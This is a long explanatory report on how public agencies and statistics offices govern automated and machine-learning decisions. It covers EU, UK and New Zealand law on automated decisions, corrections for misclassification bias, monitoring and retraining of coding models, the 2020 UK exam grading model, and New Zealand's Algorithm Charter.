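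Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The housing model would count as high-risk. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 86 would therefore not apply to a program that suspends a benefit after a missed deadline, although the suspension could still be an automated decision under the GDPR.

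The date the right takes effect is less clear. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable. The main obligations for systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. But the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, and the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions.

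People appear to have had this right since August, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027. An agency could argue that no such system is legally high-risk yet, so it has nothing to explain under Article 86. A court could respond that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed the right if they had wanted to. An agency that prepares explanations now will not have to rely on the postponement as a defense.

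### When a decision counts as automated

The restriction in Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. If the software itself refuses the housing payment, all three conditions are clearly met.

The law is harder to apply when an official signs a decision after only a minute. The CJEU (2023) considered a similar problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her her score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

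The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it usually did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

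The ruling therefore depends on how the banks behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out. The ruling gives no percentage above which reliance becomes strong. It also concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker if the same agency produces the score and decides the case. But the judges' broad definition of a decision doesn't require two organisations, so an agency whose officials refuse nearly everyone with a low score should expect a legal challenge.

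Staff in Poland's job centres almost never changed the software's profiles, so a court could well have treated each profile as the decision. To show that its officials make the decisions, an agency would need evidence beyond an override rate, such as results from blind reviews or from tests with deliberately planted errors.

European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, so a token signature doesn't count. An official could formally meet this standard and still follow the score every time, so agencies should check how officials decide in practice as well as whether they are able to change the decision.

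### What happens if the decision is automated

In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. A decision may be automated only if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.

Public agencies will mostly need the exception for decisions authorised by law. A government can pass a law that lets software refuse housing payments without an official's involvement, but that law must also meet the GDPR's other requirements. According to the judgment, it must include measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and must at least give those affected the right to have a person intervene, to give their view and to challenge the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, face further limits.

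So the GDPR does not guarantee that a person will see the woman's application before the agency refuses it. In an authorised system, she may get a human review only after the refusal and only if she asks.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result and stop the system. The agency must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules don't require an official to approve every case, so an agency could meet the duty by monitoring the system as a whole.

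The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the studies Green cites found that the bias persisted after training. Article 14 is part of the postponed rules and will apply to the housing model from 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarified the scope of the grace period for some systems already on the market.

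People in New Zealand have no general right to have a human make a decision about them. *Rules and best practice in NZ for algorithm and AI system delivery* describes individual statutes that allow agencies to automate particular decisions, often on condition that a person can act instead. General principles of administrative law also give some protection. In its 2026 letter, the Office of the Ombudsman advised that an agency may have to show that no input effectively fettered an official's discretion. If managers expected the official to refuse everyone above 60 per cent, the official would have had little discretion. Before relying on damaging information the woman did not know about, the agency may also need to let her comment on it.

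### The UK's looser rules

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it in February 2026 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation can now make significant decisions solely by software without meeting one of Article 22's exceptions, if it has a lawful basis for using the data and applies safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

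The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data. An agency that uses software to decide disability benefit claims from medical records still needs either the person's explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. Government agencies probably gain less from the new law than companies do, because the old one already allowed automated decisions authorised by law.

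Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The housing score is a form of profiling, so they would need to examine closely whether the minute the official spends on the file counts as meaningful involvement.

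The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, has advised that reviewers must not apply a system's recommendation routinely. They should have the authority and competence to reject it, and should weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors. An official with a minute per file would struggle to do this. The advice predates the 2025 Act but deals with the same problem.

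Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. This could give agencies certainty, but a minister under pressure to cut costs could set a low standard. UK courts may consider the two CJEU judgments but don't have to follow them, because they came after the UK left the EU's legal system.

If the official's involvement was meaningful, these safeguards do not apply, and the woman has to rely on other law to get reasons for the decision. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although many statutes and court rulings require them in particular situations.

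| Law | Software refuses alone | Official signs after seeing the score | What the woman can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | No general ban; some statutes permit automation on conditions | No general test of human involvement | Findings, evidence and actual reasons, on request, in both cases |
| GDPR | Unlawful without an exception, normally a law with safeguards | Same rules if the score largely determines the result | How the system used her data, if the decision counts as automated |
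| EU AI Act | System must allow effective oversight from December 2027 | Same duty | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision; start date open to dispute |
| UK | Lawful with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Same rules if the involvement was not meaningful | Information about the decision, if it was solely automated |

The woman has the broadest right to reasons in New Zealand, and the strongest protection from a purely automated refusal under the GDPR.

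### Which duties reach official statistics

Most of these duties do not apply to a statistics office that codes survey answers. A wrong occupation code in a survey has no legal or similarly significant effect on the person who answered, so Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's new rules do not apply. Annex III of the AI Act does not list official statistics, so Articles 14 and 86 would not cover a coding model used only for statistics.

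The GDPR's ordinary rules on security, accuracy and lawful use still apply while the data can identify people. It treats statistics as a separate purpose on the understanding that nobody will use the results or the underlying personal data to make decisions about particular people. It also allows countries to limit some rights, including access, if exercising them would seriously hinder statistical work.

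In New Zealand, the Office of the Ombudsman limits the right to reasons under section 23 to decisions that directly affect the requester's rights and interests. Bocacao accepted that people cannot demand reasons for a model of total migration, but argued that someone could ask why the model had provisionally classified her as a migrant. That argument seems too broad if the classification is only used to calculate a total. She would have a much better case if another agency used the classification to decide what she was entitled to.

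So the duties depend on how an agency uses a code, not on which office's software produced it. If an agency covered by any of these laws used a code from a tool like the Australian occupation coder to refuse someone a licence, it would have to consider its duties to that person. It would also need enough information from the statistics office to explain the code.

A company can request reasons under section 23, for example if an agency refuses it a grant because of its industry code. If the code is wrong, the company can't use the GDPR, which protects only living people. A self-employed builder might be able to.

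### The case for looser rules

Supporters of looser rules can argue that such rules save time and money. Requiring an official to examine every Winter Energy Payment in New Zealand would delay help for hundreds of thousands of people and prevent very few errors. Software also applies the same rule to everyone, whereas two officials may decide identical applications differently.

If a rule requires a person in every decision, the official may simply sign off on what the software decided. The agency then pays for the official's time without making the person affected any safer. Evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that an official can even make results worse if the software is better at the task. It may be more honest for an agency to admit that software made the decision and to spend the money on a proper review for those who want one.

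This works well for approvals, which few people want to contest, but refusals are harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that software refuses 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongly. In the first arrangement, an official checks every refusal in advance and corrects half the errors. In the second, applicants have to ask for a review, which 20 per cent of those wrongly refused and 5 per cent of the others do. Reviewers correct 90 per cent of the errors they see.

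| Arrangement (invented figures) | Reviews | Errors corrected | Errors left | Reviews per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official checks every refusal first | 10,000 | 250 | 250 | 40 |
| Review on request | 575 | 90 | 410 | About 6 |

Review on request uses staff time far more efficiently than advance checks, but leaves many more people without money they are owed. About 56 per cent of wrongly refused applicants would have to request a review for it to correct as many errors as the advance checks. The people least likely to ask may be those who most need the payment, such as people who are ill or read English poorly. Robodebt had the same weakness because it relied on individuals to object.

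### The case against

Opponents mainly object that looser rules shift the work of finding errors from the agency to the applicant, who knows much less about the system. In the Austrian case, the CJEU said that people can't effectively use their right to challenge a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. A government that relaxes the duty to involve a person should therefore strengthen the duty to explain. It could require agencies to include the main facts and a simple route to review in every refusal letter, instead of waiting for people to ask. More of the wrongly refused applicants would then come forward, though probably not all.

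Writing reasons can also help an agency correct a decision before issuing it, rather than after a later review. New Zealand's courts have recognised that decision-makers can change their minds while writing their reasons, according to the Office of the Ombudsman. An official who starts to write that the woman's income is too high may notice that the file contains last year's figure. Software that adds a paragraph of reasons to a refusal leaves the refusal unchanged unless its developers have built in a check that can reverse it.

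The case for looser rules is therefore strongest for approvals and simple calculations that people can easily check. Before sending refusals, an agency could have officials examine the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. That would cost much less than checking every refusal, and would protect some of the people who never ask for a review.

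## Testing and monitoring models in service

Random checks can protect people who never ask for a review and show an agency whether its software still works as well as it did before launch. This matters especially to statistics offices, which publish the same series of figures for decades and have to notice when a change in the figures comes from the method rather than the country.

### Five criteria for choosing an algorithm

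In 2019 the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) started a project on machine learning for statistics offices, which grew from about 10 participants to more than 120, from 23 countries. The project produced the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms, a set of five criteria for comparing old and new methods, published in UNECE's *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2021). Offices already had quality frameworks for the figures they publish. This one covers the intermediate steps in producing those figures, such as coding answers or filling in missing values (Yung, Tam and colleagues, 2022).

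The first criterion is accuracy, which means closeness to the true value. For single records, an office can measure it by the share of correct codes or the F1 score. For missing values, the spread of the filled-in values matters too. If an office filled every missing income with the average, its typical error might be small, but the lowest and highest of those incomes would disappear from the data. For a published figure, the usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. An estimate that is on average 3 points too high, with a standard deviation of 2 points, has a mean squared error of 9 + 4 = 13. UNECE warns that these results hold only for new data that resembles the test data.

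Explainability is how well people can understand the way inputs affect a prediction. UNECE recommends methods for improving it, including Shapley values and counterfactuals, but offers no score for it. Its best example of why explainability matters is a system that predicted the risk of pneumonia from X-rays. The system had learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine, because doctors usually used portable machines for patients in critical condition. It could score well in tests at one hospital and fail at another that used the same machine for everyone.

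UNECE proposes two tests of reproducibility. In the first, someone repeats the work with the same data and code and should get the same results. Statistical offices generally can't give outsiders identifiable data, so a colleague who did not build the model runs this test. In the second, statisticians try other suitable algorithms and have to explain any significant differences in the results. Agreement between models proves little if they learned from the same miscoded answers.

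Timeliness normally means the time between the period a figure describes and its publication. UNECE adds the time an office needs to develop a method, including any work on training data, and to process the data.

To measure cost-effectiveness, UNECE suggests dividing accuracy by cost and working out how long the office will take to recover its initial investment. The first measure can mislead. Suppose one model costs $10,000 a year and has an F1 score of 0.60, while another costs $20,000 and scores 0.90. The cheaper model gives more accuracy per dollar, but few offices would want to publish figures based on it. An office would do better to set a minimum accuracy and then compare the costs of the models that reach it.

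An algorithm that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. A random forest may be more accurate than a single decision tree, but it is much harder to explain. UNECE would weigh the criteria according to the model's purpose. Staff who choose from a model's top three suggestions mainly need those suggestions to be accurate, whereas a forecast that affects economic policy may call for a model people can understand. Frequent retraining should keep a model accurate, but each new version may code the same answer differently, which makes this year's figures harder to compare with last year's.

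Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting algorithmic fairness to quality dimensions in machine learning in official statistics*, argue for adding fairness to the five quality criteria. They point out that treating fairness only as a matter of law or ethics influences which groups a statistical office examines. For example, the law may require the office to look at sex and ethnicity when its model performs worst for people with several jobs. Treating fairness as a quality criterion would lead the office to measure accuracy for many groups as well as overall. Such checks matter even though official statistics are not used to decide individual cases, because a model that understates need in one region can leave people there without a clinic or a school.

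### Why accurate records can give a wrong total

Suppose an office uses a model to classify 10,000 firms by whether their websites include a webshop. In fact, 1,000 do. The model correctly identifies 90 per cent of the firms with a webshop (its sensitivity) and 95 per cent of those without one (its specificity).

The model finds 900 of the 1,000 webshops and wrongly counts 450 of the 9,000 other firms as webshops. It classifies 9,450 of the 10,000 firms correctly, so its accuracy is 94.5 per cent. But the office counts 1,350 webshops, or 13.5 per cent of firms, when the true share is 10 per cent. Statisticians call this misclassification bias.

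Even a very accurate model can produce a biased count. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a model with a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent. Among 100,000 firms, of which 10,000 are webshops, the model would count 10,350 webshops. More data does not help, because the error grows in proportion to the number of firms.

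The total is right only when the model misses as many webshops as it wrongly counts. A model that missed 400 of the 1,000 webshops and wrongly counted 400 other firms would be only 92 per cent accurate, but its total would be correct. An office that chose between models by their accuracy on individual records could therefore pick the one that gives a worse total.

If the office knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the total. The share that the model counts has two parts:

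counted share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (counted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85, or 10 per cent.

The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which firms the model got wrong. If a benefits agency used a model with the same error rates to flag suspicious claims, a third of the flagged claimants would be innocent, and correcting the total would not help them.

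### When the correction fails

The office has to estimate the two error rates from cases that people have checked, and small errors in these estimates can change the corrected share considerably. With 200 ordinary firms in the test set, the estimate of specificity could easily be off by two percentage points. If the estimate were 93 per cent instead of 95, the corrected share would be 7.8 per cent, and at 97 per cent it would be 12.1 per cent.

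With very few test cases, the formula can give an impossible result. In another example from Meertens and colleagues, a model counts 10 webshops among 100 firms, and a tiny test set gives an estimated sensitivity of 80 per cent and specificity of 60 per cent. The formula then gives minus 75 webshops. A model that wrongly counted 40 per cent of ordinary firms as webshops would almost certainly have counted more than 10, so the estimated rates must be wrong. The researchers developed a method that rules out such impossible values. It had a lower mean squared error than existing methods on real company tax returns.

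The formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. Such a model is no better than guessing, so its count contains no information about the true share.

Another problem arises when error rates differ between groups. Suppose the model recognises only 60 per cent of webshops in a region where many sites use a minority language. If 10 per cent of firms there have webshops, the model counts 10.5 per cent. Correcting this with the national rates gives 6.5 per cent, which is much less accurate. An office that measured errors by group, as Schenk and Kern advise, might notice the error.

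The method extends to many categories but requires an error rate for each pair of true and assigned codes. France's 732 industry codes would require more than half a million rates, far more than an office could estimate by hand-coding a sample. The method could still correct totals for a few broad groups.

Conditions also change over time, which affects the choice of correction. One alternative, the calibration estimator (which is different from calibrating confidence scores), starts from the model's answers. In the first example, two-thirds of the firms that the model counted as having webshops did have them, and so did about 1.2 per cent of the rest. The office multiplies the number of firms in each group by that group's share and adds the results. Kloos, Meertens and colleagues (2020) found in *Comparing correction methods to reduce misclassification bias* that this estimator works best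 in most applications.

But it works less well once the true share changes. The table shows what happens if webshops grow from 10 to 15 per cent of firms while the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 15% |
| Model's count, uncorrected | 13.5% | 17.8% |
| Corrected with sensitivity and specificity | 10% | 15% |
| Calibration estimator, using first-year checks | 10% | 12.8% |

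The calibration estimator captures little more than half of the growth, less than the uncorrected count. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021) show in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* that a larger test set does not remove this bias. They advise against using the estimator for regular series unless the office has new training and test data for each period. It can still be the better choice if the model is poor or the share has hardly changed. *A new generic method to improve machine learning applications in official statistics* presents a later correction for time series, which had a lower mean squared error than the alternatives in a wide variety of settings.

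In his thesis, *Misclassification bias in statistical learning* (2021), Meertens concludes that offices can use these models as long as they correct the bias adequately. This condition is demanding because every correction depends on people continuing to code cases by hand. An office that cuts hand-coding to save resources may lose the information it needs to trust its totals.

### Watching for drift

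A model becomes less accurate when the incoming data or the right answers change, which statisticians call drift. INSEE's model for coding firms' activities had this problem from the start. It was right 89 per cent of the time on data from the old company register, but only 80 per cent on a small hand-coded set from the new one. Firms were registering through a new channel and writing longer descriptions.

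Faria, Randriamanana and Seimandi, in *Retraining strategies for an economic activity classification model*, describe how INSEE monitors the model. Every night, a program collects the descriptions that firms submitted, the codes the model proposed and its confidence in each. Staff can then compare the mix of codes between two periods, see how many cases the software coded alone and check whether descriptions have become longer.

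These signals are quick and easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the model assigns the food delivery code to twice as many firms as last year, it may be making mistakes, or the number of food delivery firms may have doubled. A model can also misclassify a new kind of business with high confidence, and then neither the confidence scores nor the number of referrals will show a problem.

INSEE has people code samples from the register. They see the description and other registration details and choose a code themselves. The samples need to include cases that the software coded alone. Each case takes about a minute, so the first 8,400 or so took roughly 140 hours. INSEE uses their codes to estimate the model's accuracy for each month, with a margin of error.

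The margin of error limits how small a change in accuracy an office can detect. With 400 random cases a month and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the margin is about four percentage points either way, so a fall to 78 per cent could easily be chance. Reducing it to one point would require about 6,100 cases a month, which would take 100 hours to code. Most offices would do better to combine several months of smaller samples and accept that they will notice slow changes late.

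As in the census project, the codes that people choose are an imperfect benchmark. INSEE compared its simple model with CamemBERT, a more complex French language model, on part of its hand-coded set. In 17 per cent of cases, both models chose the same code and the person chose a different one. Faria and colleagues looked at these cases and often found it unclear whether the person was right. The simple model's measured accuracy in this test was 75 per cent, but a good part of its apparent error may be due to mistakes by the human coders. The researchers want difficult descriptions to be coded twice, as INSEE did for the census.

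CamemBERT scored 76 per cent, a gain of one point, which INSEE considered too small to justify switching. Many of the reference codes were doubtful, so a difference that small is weak evidence that CamemBERT is more accurate.

### Retraining and going back

Faria and colleagues propose retraining the model every three to six months. Retraining more often would help it learn about new kinds of business sooner, but INSEE checks each new model thoroughly before using it, and this takes time. A fall in monthly accuracy below a set level would also trigger retraining.

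Complaints can also reveal a model's errors. When INSEE accepts many requests from similar firms to correct their codes, the model is probably making a systematic error, so staff correct the relevant training examples and retrain it. Other agencies could do the same with successful appeals. But complaints can't replace random checks, as Robodebt showed.

An office also has to decide how much old data to keep. More examples generally help, but old codes may reflect businesses that have since changed. INSEE tried different starting years, and accuracy stayed between 77 and 78 per cent. The researchers suggest keeping perhaps three to five years of older data. Codes that the model itself assigned need more care, since they can pass on its mistakes, as Sicore's codes may have done.

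A new model sometimes turns out worse than the old one, so an agency should be able to return to the old version quickly (a rollback). INSEE makes this possible by keeping numbered versions of its models and training sets. Before switching, it is safer to run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks, without acting on its results, and have staff look at the cases where the two differ.

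Restoring the old model does not correct the errors the new one has already made. A statistics office has to recode the affected records and may have to revise published figures. A benefits agency has to reopen cases and repay people, so it needs a record of which model version handled each case.

### INSEE's move to a new industry classification

An agency can't return to an old model if the codes have changed. INSEE faces this problem with NACE Rev. 2.1, the revised European classification of economic activities. INSEE's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* (2025) describes the office's plan to assign both old and new codes from 2025, improve its new classifier during 2026 and switch fully in 2027, while keeping the old codes for certain uses.

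The French version grows from 732 codes to 746. Software can convert 551 of the old codes from a table because each has exactly one new code. The other 181 each have more than one possible replacement. Most have two, but two of the old codes have 38 each. These 181 codes cover 1.4 million of the 2.7 million firms' records in the new register, so the table alone converts fewer than half of the records.

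Staff began coding ambiguous cases by hand in mid-2024 and had coded about 27,000 by the time of the 2025 account. Coding all 1.4 million would take one person more than 14 years at a minute each. INSEE therefore used LLMs to label the rest, with two methods. One worked like ClassifAI and had the LLM choose among codes whose official notes resembled the firm's description. The other gave it only the codes that the conversion table allows for the firm's old code.

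The second method gives the LLM a much easier choice, but it depends on the old code being right. If a bakery was wrongly coded as a restaurant, every option on the list could be wrong. INSEE instructed the LLM to indicate whether the old code matched the description, and to return no code if the description was too vague. Software then checked the format of each answer and looked for hallucinations, which here would include codes that do not exist.

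INSEE used the 27,000 hand-coded cases to measure how well the LLMs did. It also treated the LLMs like several human coders and tried combining their answers by majority vote, by weighted vote and by consulting them in a fixed order. An office that uses its hand-coded cases to choose the best combination should keep some of them back for a final test, or it will overestimate how well that combination performs.

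The rebuilt training set contains about 2 million records, about 700,000 fewer than the register it came from. INSEE reports that the relabelling left the distribution of the data unchanged and that a classifier trained on the new set performs about as well as the previous one. This is a good result for a change that could have taken years. But if the missing records are mainly those with vague descriptions, the classifier was trained on easier cases than it will have to classify in practice. Monthly random checks would show whether this affects its accuracy.

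INSEE describes the relabelling as a one-off experiment that it did not intend to repeat in regular production. This made using LLMs less risky, because staff could check the labels before anything depended on them and a later change in an LLM would not affect the classifier.

### When the model belongs to a vendor

An agency that sends every case to a vendor's LLM gives up much of this control, because the vendor may update the model or withdraw the version that the agency tested. Suppose an office tries a new version on 1,000 answers with known codes, and accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent. The new version could have corrected 45 codes and introduced 35 new errors. At least 80 codes would then have changed, and if many of them belong to one occupation, the published figure for that occupation will jump.

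The office should compare the number of answers the old and new versions put in each category, as well as their overall accuracy. It should also code one period's answers with both versions, so that users of the statistics can see how much of a change comes from the software. It has to do this before the vendor withdraws the old version, because afterwards it cannot repeat its earlier work or roll back.

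An LLM's answers to the same question also vary, because it usually picks among likely words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how the vendor's computers process a request can change the result. Random differences mostly cancel out in a large total, whereas a new version can shift thousands of codes in the same direction. But if an LLM would recommend refusing an individual applicant in six runs out of ten, the recommendation she gets from a single run depends largely on chance. An agency can run doubtful cases several times and send those with conflicting answers to a person.

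This variation also makes UNECE's first test of reproducibility hard to pass. The agency can at least store each answer with the model version, the instructions and any documents it supplied. An auditor could then see what the model was given and how it answered, even if she could not reproduce the answer.

Confidentiality is also a problem, especially for statistics offices, which promise people that nobody outside will see their answers. Removing names is not always enough, because other details can identify a person, such as being the only vet in a village. An agency's contract with a vendor should state whether the vendor may keep the text it receives or train on it, who can read it and in which country the vendor stores it. An agency that runs an openly published model, as the US Census Bureau does with Llama, can keep the same version for as long as it likes and has more say over where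 the data goes, but it needs staff who can maintain the system.

InKyung Choi of UNECE lists procurement restrictions and the higher stakes of errors among the obstacles statistics offices face with AI. The two are connected, since an office that can't easily change suppliers has little choice when a new version of a model makes its figures worse.

### Reviewing a model before launch

Monitoring finds problems after a model has begun to affect people or figures. Statistics Canada uses its Framework for Responsible Machine Learning Processes to try to find them earlier. The framework has four themes: respect for people, respect for data, sound application and sound methods. It overlaps with much of UNECE's criteria, but also requires a project to benefit Canadians, prevent harm and protect privacy.

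The project team answers a checklist about its own work. Colleagues from outside the team review the answers, and a scientific committee then questions the methods before the model goes into production. This is more demanding than self-assessment alone because the reviewers have no stake in the project. But they work for the same office and may share its assumptions about what matters to the public.

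In the UK, an outside body, the Office for Statistics Regulation, checks whether official statistics follow a code of practice based on trustworthiness, quality and value. The office is part of the UK Statistics Authority, and its guidance applies these principles to models of any kind, from a simple formula to machine learning. For trustworthiness, an agency should be open about the model and clear about who is responsible for it. Quality requires suitable data and methods and thorough testing. To show value, the agency needs to explain what the model is for and why a simpler approach would not do. A review the regulator published in March 2021 had already shown what can happen without public confidence.

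### The 2020 exam grades

In 2020, governments across the UK cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers instead graded and ranked their pupils in each subject. In England, the exams regulator Ofqual worried that teachers' grades would be too generous, so it used a model to predict how many pupils at each school should get each grade, based mainly on the school's recent results and the pupils' earlier attainment. The model then assigned those grades to pupils following the teachers' rankings.

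Nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades in England, which largely decide university places, were lower than teachers had proposed. The national results were fairly close to those of earlier years, as the government wanted. But if nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in a subject, even an excellent pupil there would not normally get it. The smallest classes kept their teachers' grades because the model could not reliably predict their results. Private schools have more small classes, so this favoured their pupils.

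The totals for the exam grades looked reasonable, but many individual grades were indefensible. The webshop example had the opposite problem, with a wrong total despite mostly correct results for single firms. By 17 August, four days after A-level results day, all four UK nations had let pupils have the grade their teachers had estimated if it was higher.

The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the models used in all four nations. It found that the exam bodies had acted with integrity and worked hard under great pressure, and that winning public confidence in any model would have been difficult in those circumstances. It also thought they had been too confident about what a model could do. The models had to predict one grade for each pupil in each subject while keeping national standards steady and treating every group fairly.

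The regulator concluded that public confidence depends on much more than a model's technical design. People needed to understand the approach and its limits before results day, and the exam bodies had done too little to test whether the public would accept it. They should also have paid more attention to unusual results for individuals, and pupils needed a clear way to appeal. Outside experts could have helped with some of this. The Royal Statistical Society offered two to Ofqual, but they did not take part because a confidentiality agreement would have restricted what they could say in public.

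The regulator argued that models can still be useful to governments if agencies are open about them, test them rigorously and make sure they meet a public need. But better communication would have helped only to a limited extent, because a pupil who fully understood that her grade depended on earlier pupils' results at her school might well have been angrier, and with good reason.

### Newer guidance for statistics offices

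Recent guidance gives more weight to how models affect people. The Living Library's *Responsible AI for Official Statistics Framework* summarises UNECE's newer AI framework, whose principles include fairness, accountability, transparency and validity. Schenk and Kern had found fairness missing from the five criteria. UNECE's *Ethics in Official Statistics* (2026) covers ethics in statistical work more generally and has a chapter on dilemmas.

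The older framework is still in use. *Responsible AI and Algorithmic Adoption in Methodology Development for National Statistical Offices*, which The Living Library summarises, ends with an evaluation checklist aligned with it. German statisticians have argued that a framework for machine learning is also needed at national level. Saidani and Dumpert (2024) point out in *Quality Dimensions of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* that existing quality manuals assume classical methods. *AI and quality in official statistics* (2025), from the World Statistics Congress, examines how offices can assure the quality of work done with LLMs.

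In December 2026, Ukraine's State Statistics Service declared 2027 its year of AI and announced a draft policy on using AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The draft covers statistical production, including automatic coding and error detection, and supporting tasks such as writing code and documentation. It also covers office administration and services for the public, such as answering questions about data and helping firms complete their returns.

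Under the policy, staff may use only approved tools, and specialists will keep control of the results. The service will tell users when it has used AI to produce official statistics. The policy will set out which data staff may use with AI and how they should assess risks and check results. It will not be final until staff have discussed it and the service has formally approved it.

The service's acting head, Artem Rudko, hopes AI will give specialists more time for analysis and better methods without extra resources. The service already runs StatGPT, a chat tool that finds data for users, and about 155 people a day used it in November. The service relies on a partnership with Microsoft for models and computing power. It also wants StatGPT to advise firms on their new industry codes when Ukraine moves to its own version of NACE 2.1 on 1 January 2027.

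Using StatGPT to advise firms on which code to report is riskier than it may seem. A coding error inside the office affects one record, and a specialist may catch it. But if StatGPT misreads the conversion table, it could give every firm in an industry the same wrong advice. The firms would then report the wrong code, and the office could mistake their answers for independent evidence that the code was right.

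## Charters, impact assessments and public registers

Ukraine's statistics service is writing an AI policy for its own staff, but some governments have adopted rules that apply to many agencies. New Zealand agencies sign a charter, which is a list of commitments. Canada requires an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of a system's likely effects that officials usually complete before using the system. The UK and the United States rely more on algorithm registers, which are public lists describing the systems agencies use.

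| Instrument | What an agency does | Who checks | If the agency does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's Algorithm Charter | Rates its algorithms by risk and applies six commitments to the risky ones | The agency itself | No penalty |
| Canada's impact assessment | Scores each system, publishes the result and takes the precautions required for that score | Treasury Board staff, and outside experts for all but the lowest-risk systems | The Treasury Board can take any measure that the law on public finances allows |
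| UK transparency records | Describes a tool in a standard format | Anyone who reads the record | No legal penalty |
| US AI inventories | Lists its uses of AI every year and publishes those that are not exempt | Congress's auditors, at some agencies | The auditors recommend changes but cannot order them |

### New Zealand's Algorithm Charter

In its 2018 review, Stats NZ urged agencies to keep people involved in significant decisions and to explain clearly how algorithms inform them. In July 2020 it launched the Algorithm Charter, which turned much of this advice into public promises.

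Agencies that sign data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* make six commitments. They promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, to consult the people affected, and to understand the limits of their data and manage bias. They also agree to bring a Māori perspective to their algorithms, in line with the Treaty of Waitangi, the founding agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. Finally, they commit to human oversight and to regular peer review to look for unintended consequences.

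Human oversight has a narrow meaning here. The agency has to name a contact for questions from the public, give people a way to challenge decisions and explain what role humans play in making them, but it does not have to let a human decide anything. An agency whose software stops payments without an official's involvement could keep this commitment by saying so publicly, naming a contact and offering an appeal.

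The charter has no technical definition of an algorithm, because a very simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one. Instead, each agency uses a risk matrix to rate its algorithms by how likely they are to cause unintended harm and how serious that harm would be. The agency concentrates on algorithms with high ratings and can leave out most of its everyday business rules.

This keeps the work manageable, but the rating depends on what the agency already knows. If staff have never measured a system's errors, they may believe that harm is unlikely and rate the risk as low. The agency can then skip the peer review that would have found the errors.

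Nobody outside the agency has to confirm the rating. The charter is voluntary and has no legal force. The government did not set up a formal process to monitor whether signatories keep their promises.

### The charter's first year

Stats NZ commissioned Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the charter after a year. The terms of the review excluded changes to the charter's wording and to its voluntary status, so the consultants could not fully examine whether it should be binding. They interviewed 25 agencies and experts and surveyed others.

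The *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (data.govt.nz, 2021) reported that 27 agencies had signed the charter, including more than half of government departments, and that support for it was almost universal. The Ministry of Justice had published a list of its operational algorithms, with the purpose, users and risk rating of each. The police had commissioned and published a review of their algorithms. Some agencies had chosen simpler, less accurate models because people could oversee them more easily, and some were asking vendors harder questions about how their models worked.

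These are useful changes for a document with no legal force. Some might have happened anyway, since agencies were also adopting other rules on privacy and data ethics, and Taylor Fry could not always separate the effects.

The risk matrix was less popular. Some agencies thought it was too easy to "game" because each agency rated itself. When agencies shared examples, some suspected that the owner of an important algorithm had understated its risk. The agencies with the most advanced algorithms were the least likely to find the matrix useful, and several had replaced it with their own tools.

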